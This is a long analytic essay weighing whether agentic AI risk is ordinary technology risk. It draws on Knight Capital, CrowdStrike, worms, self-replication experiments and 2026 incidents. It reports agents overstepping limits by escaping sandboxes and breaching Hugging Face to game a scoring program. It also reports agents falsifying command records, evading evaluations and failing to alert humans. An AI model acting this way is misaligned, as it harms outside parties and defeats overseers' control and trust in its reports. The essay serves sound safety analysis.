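Knight is one of the best historical precedents for the claim that agentic AI risks are the same in kind as ordinary technology risks. The SEC wrote that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Proponents of the ordinary-risk view could say the same of the PocketOS deletion. But the case is evidence against the claim that companies will adopt the safeguards they need, because the ones Knight lacked were cheap and some were already required by law.

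### One fault on millions of machines

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of attack, and the company frequently updates it with new information about threats. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates contained 21 input fields where the software expected 20. The software tried to read data that was not there, and Windows crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The update reached about 8.5 million Windows systems and seriously affected airlines, hospitals and supermarkets, as Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD* reported. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft.

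CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that about 99% of its Windows installations were not back online until July 29. The company then added checks on the number of inputs and began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first.

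CrowdStrike had tested the feature beforehand in several ways, but The Hacker News (2024) reports that the tests used a wildcard, a setting that accepts any value, for the 21st field. The company's March and April updates did the same, and the July update was the first to make real use of the field. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several layers of protection at once.

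The same thing could happen with agents, since thousands of companies may build theirs on one model. A weakness in that model would be present in all of their agents, and a second copy of the model used to check the first one's work could have the same weakness. In 2024, differences between operating systems limited the damage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. A customer that ran one of these alongside Windows would have lost only part of its systems.

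### Where agents differ from worms

Slammer could attack only one flaw in one family of products. Patching a machine protected it from the worm permanently, so the pool of possible victims could only shrink. If *s* is the share of the original pool still open to attack, *b* in the growth rule becomes *bs*, and the worm starts to die out once *bs* falls below *r*. For instance, if copying is initially twice as fast as removal, closing more than half of the pool is enough.

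An agent that could find new weaknesses would add to the pool of vulnerable machines as defenders patched others. Patching would still help, but *s* could rise again after each round, so defenders would have to find and close weaknesses at least as fast as the agent found them. None of the five accidents involved a program that could find new weaknesses, so they are good precedents for copying, speed and shared faults but poor ones for a program that adapts to its opponents.

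Slammer's fixed design also helped defenders. Its author made two mistakes in the code that picked random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, and the worm could not correct them. Its packets all looked alike and went to a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few important services used, so administrators could block them with little disruption. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking a worm that used the port for ordinary web traffic could do more harm than the worm itself. Defenders would face a similar problem with an agent that worked through normal websites and varied its methods.

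An agent's size is a large disadvantage, though. The larger of two models in a recent replication test has 122 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which fill 122 gigabytes at one byte each. Sending that much data over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost three hours, while Slammer could send tens of thousands of copies of itself over the same connection every second. The receiving machine also needs expensive AI chips. Most computers lack them, and the chips' owners are likely to notice if someone else is using them. Such an agent would spread much more slowly than Slammer, so defenders would have time to raise *r*.

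### Tests of agents that copy themselves

A language model cannot normally read its own weights, the file of parameters that it runs on. However, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to the file can copy it like any other file and start a second instance. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agent whose model runs on the developer's servers would first have to get the file off those servers.

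*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the tests of the 122-billion-parameter model. In more than 1,000 runs, Palisade Research, a group that investigates dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to break into another machine and copy themselves to it. The model refused in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it gained full control of the target 64% of the time and produced a working copy nine times (19%). It often failed after gaining control, when a second agent had to find the model's files. A smaller model gained full control in 36% of 25 runs and never completed a copy. The researchers gave the agents a good deal of help, including a scaffold, targets with known types of weakness, and suitable hardware.

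A second team, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, built a prototype worm around an open-weight model small enough for a single AI chip. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them in about 53% of cases, and then copied itself in 88%. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for the whole sequence. The researchers had again done much of the work in advance, giving the agent built-in functions for each stage of an attack and ready-made tools for copying itself. The prototype ran its model on the machines it took over, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

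Neither rate alone determines how fast such an agent would spread, because that also depends on how often it tries. A population grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. An agent that succeeds 19% of the time needs at least six attempts in its lifetime to do that, and one that succeeds 37% of the time needs at least three. Slammer had a far lower success rate but made far more attempts. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the type it attacked, only about one packet in 57,000 could find a victim, but each copy sent around 4,000 packets a second.

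An agent would presumably succeed much less often against properly maintained systems than it did in these tests, so it would need more attempts. The tests show that agents can spread under favourable conditions when instructed to, but they reveal little about how an agent would behave without such instructions. In that respect they differ from the 2026 incidents in which test agents attacked outside systems.

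*Self-Replicating Language Models* also notes that exact copies do not evolve, because evolution requires some variation between parent and offspring. In its experiments, tiny models of at most 1.2 million parameters replicated differently, by writing the code and training material for their successors. But an agent can adapt without evolving, whereas Slammer's copies could only repeat an attack that had failed. According to Clark, when the prototype worm failed against a machine, other copies tried again and worked out different approaches, although they all ran the same model.

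### Ordinary faults in a two-week trial

Most agent failures don't involve copying. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and used either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

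Many of the failures would be familiar to a system administrator. In one experiment, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages with a comment and another question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words. Email systems have long had the same problem when two automatic replies answer each other. The researchers set up the loop on purpose and it cost little, but it showed that the agents had no rule for when to stop.

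In an earlier attempt to cause a loop, the researchers asked one of the same two agents to keep checking a file. It started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled an agent's mail server. Time limits and storage quotas, which both predate the web, are the usual remedies for such faults.

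Other failures look more like those of a badly trained employee. One agent refused to give an outsider a Social Security number from its owner's email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. Another tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its own email setup, which left the message in the online mailbox but meant its owner could no longer use email through the agent. A clerk might release or withhold a number depending on how someone phrased the request, but a conventional program would not. The claim that agentic AI risks are the same in kind as ordinary technology risks covers institutions as well as software, so it can account for these cases too.

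Shapira and colleagues do not fully accept the claim that agentic AI risks are the same in kind as ordinary technology risks. They write that autonomy and access create "qualitatively new" risks, because small mistakes can grow into irreversible damage. This is close to what the SEC said about Knight Capital, and it describes a difference of scale. They make a better argument when they distinguish faults that engineering can probably fix from faults inherent in how current agents work. They put prompt injection in the second group, because models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

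One case from Shapira and colleagues combines prompt injection with spreading. A researcher persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the researcher could later edit from outside. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which extended the researcher's influence to both. The weakness is not universal. In a separate test, an agent refused to publish a message containing hidden instructions for other agents and did not follow similar instructions placed in an image. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not measure how often they do. If instructions can pass between agents in ordinary conversation, they can spread through a network without copying a model, and so without the 122 gigabytes that would slow down a self-copying agent.

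## The case that capable agents cross a threshold

The threshold view starts from the possibility that a capable AI agent, unlike a worn valve or a faulty program, might look for a way around a safeguard that conflicts with its goal. Much of safety engineering developed around faults that do not adapt in this way. The Slammer worm kept sending the same packet to the same port while administrators blocked it, and Knight Capital's old code did nothing to keep itself running.

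### Safeguards as obstacles

An agent pursues a goal by finding steps toward it. If a safeguard is in the way, getting past it is one of those steps, and an agent that is good at finding steps may find that one. The agent doesn't need to be hostile or want to survive. The PocketOS agent encountered a mismatched credential and treated it as a problem to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which models taking hacking tests under reduced safeguards got past the controls that separated them from the internet.

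An engineer can't assume that a safeguard will stop a capable agent as often as it stops random errors. Suppose one in 10,000 possible sequences of commands would get past a safeguard. A program that fails at random will get past it about once in 10,000 failures, and an engineer can plan around that number. An agent that can read the safeguard's code and reason about it may pick the right sequence on an early attempt, so one in 10,000 no longer describes the danger. The usual calculation for layered defences, which multiplies the layers' failure rates, has the same weakness.

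Supporters of the ordinary-risk view have a good answer to part of this. People have always looked for ways around locks and bank vaults, and security engineers have long assumed an intelligent opponent, so the contrast with a valve shows only that agents resemble burglars more than worn parts. Capability also doesn't guarantee power, because an agent that has worked out exactly how to disable a monitor still needs access to it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that known control methods would have prevented the attack OpenAI described. They add that controlling agents takes more than applying 30-year-old security methods, and that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

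The disagreement, then, is about how capable the opponent will become. Burglars are roughly as clever as the people who design locks, but the threshold view is that agents will surpass that level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. It starts from the premise that AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level, and notes that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this example is better evidence that machines can surpass humans at some tasks than that they will surpass them at evading a company's security team. *The Problem* then argues that superintelligent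 AI would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. It attacks six theses that the group finds there:

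- Advanced AI will spread slowly through society once it exists.
- AI progress has strict speed limits.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- Control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk.
- Governments can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and give them low priority.
- Society need not prepare for risks that are not immediate.

The AI Futures Project traces most of these disagreements to a deeper one. It expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, with each generation speeding up research on the next, and that the resulting systems will be able to do the things Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's role in AI research will more likely keep growing gradually, since researchers already rely on it heavily. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump,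 but compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous and still dangerous to ski down. Steady growth can also cross a threshold. For example, a computer worm becomes an epidemic when its copying rate rises slightly above its removal rate.

The two groups also disagree about how far AI can exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance causes most of the remaining error in such tasks and people are close to the limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason they should lie at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, for example when the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", and anyone who had declared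 a limit before then would have been wrong.

That is a reason to doubt a limit at today's level, but it is little evidence of how far above that level machines could go. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting might already be near its limit. Kapoor and Narayanan have moved towards their critics on cybersecurity, which matters more for agents than forecasting does. They now say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in that field.

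### Control without alignment

The AI Futures Project considers control an important part of any safety plan, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it thinks control suits the early stages, when AI is close to human ability, and is mainly useful for giving people time to find better solutions.

To argue that capable agents cross a threshold, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password protects most people from everyone else, but nothing protects them from the Mossad. The group says ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders can assume that certain parts of their system, such as a spam filter, are not working against them, that attackers will not spend a state's resources on one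 victim, and that attackers cannot overturn the legal order that protects the victim's rights. It argues that a hostile superintelligence would violate all three assumptions. Spy agencies cannot rely on them either, so besides protecting their computers, they worry about whether their own employees are enemy agents. The group compares alignment to making sure an employee is loyal.

The comparison also supports the other side. Spy agencies apply the principle of least privilege to their employees, restricting what each can see because loyalty checks sometimes fail. An agent running in one company's cloud account also lacks the Mossad's budget, staff and government backing. It would have to gain a great deal of power before it resembled the Mossad, and the purpose of control is to keep it from gaining that power. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs, but they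 expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment.

Those who see agentic AI risks as ordinary technology risks also expect defenders to benefit from AI. The AI Futures Project replies that this won't help if the defenders' AI systems are misaligned too. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal between themselves. The group grants that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned, but worries that alignment could be so difficult that all of them would be misaligned without a concerted effort.

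Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to have simpler AI systems monitor more capable ones avoids part of this problem. A narrow program that flags unusual commands has nothing to gain from a deal, but it may be too simple to recognise what a much more capable agent is doing. The two sides still disagree about how much more capable an agent can be than its trustworthy monitors before they stop being useful.

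### Whether "speculative" risks can wait

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, unlike nuclear war, by which they mean that research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction is incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would give either catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%. Facts known only in a few offices or laboratories could also greatly change the estimate for either one. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than nuclear war, but only as a matter of degree.

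Disagreement alone does not prove this, since people can disagree about the odds of a truly random event. The objection is stronger against a related argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reject using probability estimates of AI catastrophe in policy because a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Nuclear war has hardly any record and no precise model. The AI Futures Project points out that the same is true of the erosion of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the serious risks of AI.

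The AI Futures Project also argues that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who on March 3, 2020, described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" replied that the world seldom changes quickly and that very bad outcomes were unlikely. The growthers were right, and the group concludes that great uncertainty about a danger does not justify acting as if safety were certain. It acknowledges that some scares come to nothing, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it asks only for the best available judgement.

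COVID-19 is a favourable example for the threshold view, because by March 2020 the virus was already killing people and doctors could count the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't propose ignoring speculative risks, and the AI Futures Project admits it is inferring that they advise deprioritising them. The two sides disagree about restricting AI before the uncertainty is resolved, which depends on whether evidence of danger would come early enough to be useful. Astronomers could measure the path of asteroid YR4 years before any impact, but governments would not have that time if a misaligned agent gave no sign of danger until it was strong enough to succeed.

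### Good behaviour in minor tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such signs to appear early because organisations try a system on minor work first. How much a good record in minor work reveals depends on how likely a dangerous agent would be to earn the same record. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of danger after a clean record = odds before × P(clean record if dangerous) / P(clean record if safe)

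Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a dangerous goal. A safe agent would get through six months of minor work without an incident 95% of the time. If a dangerous agent would do so only 5% of the time, a clean record reduces the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the dangerous agent behaves well whenever someone may be checking, and so also has a clean record 95% of the time, the probability stays at 10%, and another six months of the same checks would not change it.

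An agent could evade evaluation by distinguishing tests from real use. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report, the Institute for Security and Technology lists changing behaviour to evade evaluation as a warning sign. The institute proposes five warning levels. The first is no signs, and the second is signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations. This sign is a problem for any such scale, because an agent that hides its behaviour during evaluations will make the results look reassuring.

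An unsafe agent can also pass every test without deceiving anyone. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI system could succeed in going rogue. His plan for safe AI begins with making systems follow instructions on safe inputs, but they must also behave well on dangerous ones. An official who has never taken a bribe may never have been offered one. Likewise, an agent that sorts invoices has no opportunity to seize power, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the opportunity.

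Some critics of the threshold view think deception of this kind would be very hard to sustain. In the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, one participant finds it highly unlikely that models would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in other work. Even if a deceptive agent gave itself away only once in 10,000 tasks, people would have about 100 chances to notice if its copies did a million tasks. Another participant answers that people might have very little to notice. The agent might briefly think that it cannot win yet and should stop thinking about takeover, and then do honest work for years.

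Even so, people need not give an agent more access until they have better evidence. The AI Futures Project doubts they will wait, because the least cautious users determine how quickly a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok's developer briefly withdrew it, then re-released it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

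These examples show careless testing more than large transfers of power, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is not giving it control of a hospital. The deployment argument has a bigger gap, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, when an agent may have dangerous access before any customer has tried it on minor work. For agents that customers do try on minor work first, the argument assumes that a dangerous goal would be visible in work where pursuing it could not succeed, and that premise is disputed.

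### The first try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI turn the problem of untestable behaviour into a general argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains it in more detail. "Before" is the period when AI cannot kill everyone and cannot resist attempts to change its goals. "After" begins when AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. In outline, the argument runs:

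1. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, so they must do all their testing Before.
2. AI systems After will differ in an important way, because they will have a real option of overpowering people and will recognise it.
3. Test results from Before therefore apply After only if researchers correctly understand how AI systems change between the two.
4. Researchers cannot test that understanding without taking the risk itself.
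5. The methods must therefore work the first time, in a field that lacks the strong theories engineers normally need for such a feat.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine making a co-worker named Bob the dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him, so his good conduct would prove little. Researchers might instead trick an AI into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is a different system from one that sees a real opportunity. *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, makes the central point when it warns that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

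Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the complaint that their standard is unscientific. Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings before such a flight would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when they have a solid understanding of what they are building.

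*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the book dwells on reactors and spacecraft that had accidents and never mentions the many that worked. It also doubts that there is a single threshold. A participant in the discussion shares this doubt and expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. Failures would get larger along the way, so a final disaster would mean that people "had many shots and missed them all". Kapoor and Narayanan think recent incidents support this expectation of gradual change, because misbehaving agents were widely publicized while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

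Defenders of the book reply that even with a gradual approach, people could fix every failure they saw and still be unable to test the fixes on an AI that could defeat them. This is correct, but methods that can't be tested this way might still work. One participant in the same discussion gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much reassurance past successes offer. After *n* successes and no failures, it puts the chance that the next attempt fails at 1/(*n* + 2). If alignment methods had kept working through 20 increases in capability, the estimated chance of failure at the next would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. That is much lower than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but very high for a failure that could kill everyone. The rule also assumes that the next increase resembles the earlier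 ones, which they deny.

The methods may have an easier job than the book suggests. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) criticises one of the book's central arguments and claims that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Developers would then not have to give an AI human values on the first try, but they would still have to make it follow instructions in situations they could not fully test. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power leads to a different reply. "After" begins only when AI has enough power to overpower people, so if society can keep very capable systems from gaining that power, developers never face the situation they cannot test.

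### Autonomy, speed and copying together

People correct a faulty machine by noticing the fault, stopping the machine and repairing the damage. Autonomy makes a fault harder to notice, but the owner of a slow agent on one computer can still switch it off. Speed made Knight Capital's trading error very expensive, but the firm owned the servers and could shut them down. The Morris worm copied itself across the internet, but it ran a fixed program and administrators removed it within days.

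The rule for the growth of worms shows why a combination could be worse. Until someone notices a self-copying agent, nobody is removing it. If each copy makes *b* new copies a day, one agent becomes about e^(*bT*) agents in the *T* days before anyone notices:

| New copies per copy per day (*b*) | Days before anyone notices (*T*) | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 3 |
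| 0.05 | 20 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | about 22,000 |

Without self-propagation, *b* is zero and a long delay produces no extra copies. Speed can raise *b*, and autonomy lengthens *T* because no person approves the agent's steps. An agent leaves few copies to remove if it copies itself quickly but is noticed quickly, or if it goes unnoticed for weeks but copies itself slowly. An agent that copies itself quickly and goes unnoticed for weeks may be on thousands of machines before anyone tries to stop it, and switching off the original would then achieve little.

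In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, Azhar (2026) makes a similar comparison with the Morris worm. He writes that present agents can search and recombine human knowledge about networks and software, and use it with something like discretion and deception, often over long periods. As the title suggests, his argument does not depend on whether AI systems have minds.

The figure of 22,000 assumes an unlimited supply of suitable computers, but in practice the number of poorly guarded machines that can run a large model limits the number of copies. The ordinary-risk view's stronger reply is that *b* and *T* multiply in the formula, so defenders need to keep only one of them low. If a company stores its model securely, where agents cannot copy it, *b* stays at zero. Monitoring that cuts *T* from 20 days to 2 days reduces the number of copies from 22,000 to 3.

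Kapoor and Narayanan also object to treating a rogue agent as a catastrophe in itself, and would rather identify the specific harms it could do and defend against each. They consider cyberattacks an urgent case because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they think it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. An agent skilled at hacking could break into more machines and also disable the monitoring that would reveal it. To prevent anyone from correcting it, though, it would have to defeat the protection around the model file, the monitoring and the defences of its new hosts before anyone intervened. The combination argument assumes that a sufficiently capable agent could do this, whereas the ordinary-risk reply assumes that at least one safeguard would hold.

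## The 2026 incidents in which test agents attacked outside systems

In two hacking tests in July 2026, capable agents left their assigned targets when a safeguard stood between them and a goal, and attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI ran one test, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

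OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a software flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also left out the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it provides for customers' agents. It did not run its monitors of the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an action.

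*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its normal safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the research model was similar in scale to Sol, and its training had emphasised persistence and collaboration between agents.

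The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. But they could install software through a shared internal service, which had internet access. Agents used this service to post messages to each other, and escaped the sandboxes by exploiting flaws in it that its maker did not know about. Their main outside victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

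| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed this and some of the messages. |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to the service. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. |
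| July 4–7 | The agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing. |
| July 8 | Agents found a new route to the internet and started a new message board. |
| July 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. |
| July 11–12 | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems. |
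| July 13 | Hugging Face locked the agents out. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and then the public. |

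Roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Within 13 hours they had gone from one worker to administrator access across several clusters. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored files in a user's account at a firm that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

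Hugging Face cut off the attackers two days after they first ran commands on its servers, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The June 27 alert is the most significant, because staff had correctly identified the source of the activity two weeks before the attack.

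MindStudio, a software vendor, writes that commercial models refused to analyse the attack for Hugging Face's security team because the material looked like a request for hacking help. The team reportedly used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines instead. If that account is right, the safeguards on commercial models hindered the defenders, which complicates the ordinary-risk view's expectation that AI will strengthen them.

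The attack was autonomous and fast, but not self-propagating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the number on the message board grew as the company launched more. Knowledge did spread among the agents. An agent that arrived on July 11 could use credentials and techniques that others had spent days finding, and on July 19 agents running a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

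### What the agents were after

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the chains of thought. The chains of thought are better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave after the deletion, because the agents wrote them before acting. They can still give an incomplete account of what caused an action.

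Most of the trouble started with tasks the agents could not do. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the named flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved.

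Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information about it there. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour found that 97 of them were interested in the scoring program.

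Wijk and colleagues found extensive cooperation among the agents. One agent handed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget, and the successor assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the results. The investigators describe this as altruism, but several of these agents had written that their own chances were already close to zero, so they gave up little. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate, though only through an approved tool.

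The cooperation often went badly. One agent gave other agents about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote each other's work. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have, but acknowledge that this is hard to confirm without further experiments.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few declined to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board at the time joined the attack. In all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

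The last finding matters for plans that use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Hundreds of instances of two models saw an attack in progress, and none looked for a way to report it. Nobody had assigned them to monitor anything, and some wrote that they could see no way to report what they had found. Even so, a company that counted each instance as a separate chance of a warning would have greatly overestimated its protection.

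### What the investigation left open

The agents also tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent made the record of a command differ from what had happened. All the cases they found were small tests. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring program, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read. The difference matters because monitors can miss what an agent did if their logs are false.

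OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about events from June 26 to July 13. This scope excluded the message boards that agents had built during training in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster on July 19. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

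Three people had six days to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, which was far too little time, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents look better coordinated and better intentioned than they were.

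### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Giving the models their normal product instructions and scaffold reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

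These results are plausible, but they come from OpenAI, whose safeguards are in question, and it improved its monitoring methods with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues thought the missing hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though testing this was outside their scope.

A hundredfold reduction in the number of agents willing to attack would still have left seven of the 700 that took part. Seven agents might never have found one another or built anything like the message board, so harm could have fallen by much more than a hundredfold, though one agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials.

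An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI received one on June 27 but let the test continue. It has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's reason for reducing its safeguards applies to only some of them. A filter that refuses hacking tasks would make it impossible to measure how well a model hacks, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts an engineer would not. OpenAI was already running such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, and it now requires them for tests of models at least as capable as Sol.

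### The UK test

AISI's incident involved fewer agents but more direct deception of people. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, across seven models, of one hacking challenge in which agents had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. Nobody had told the agents not to use the connection against real people.

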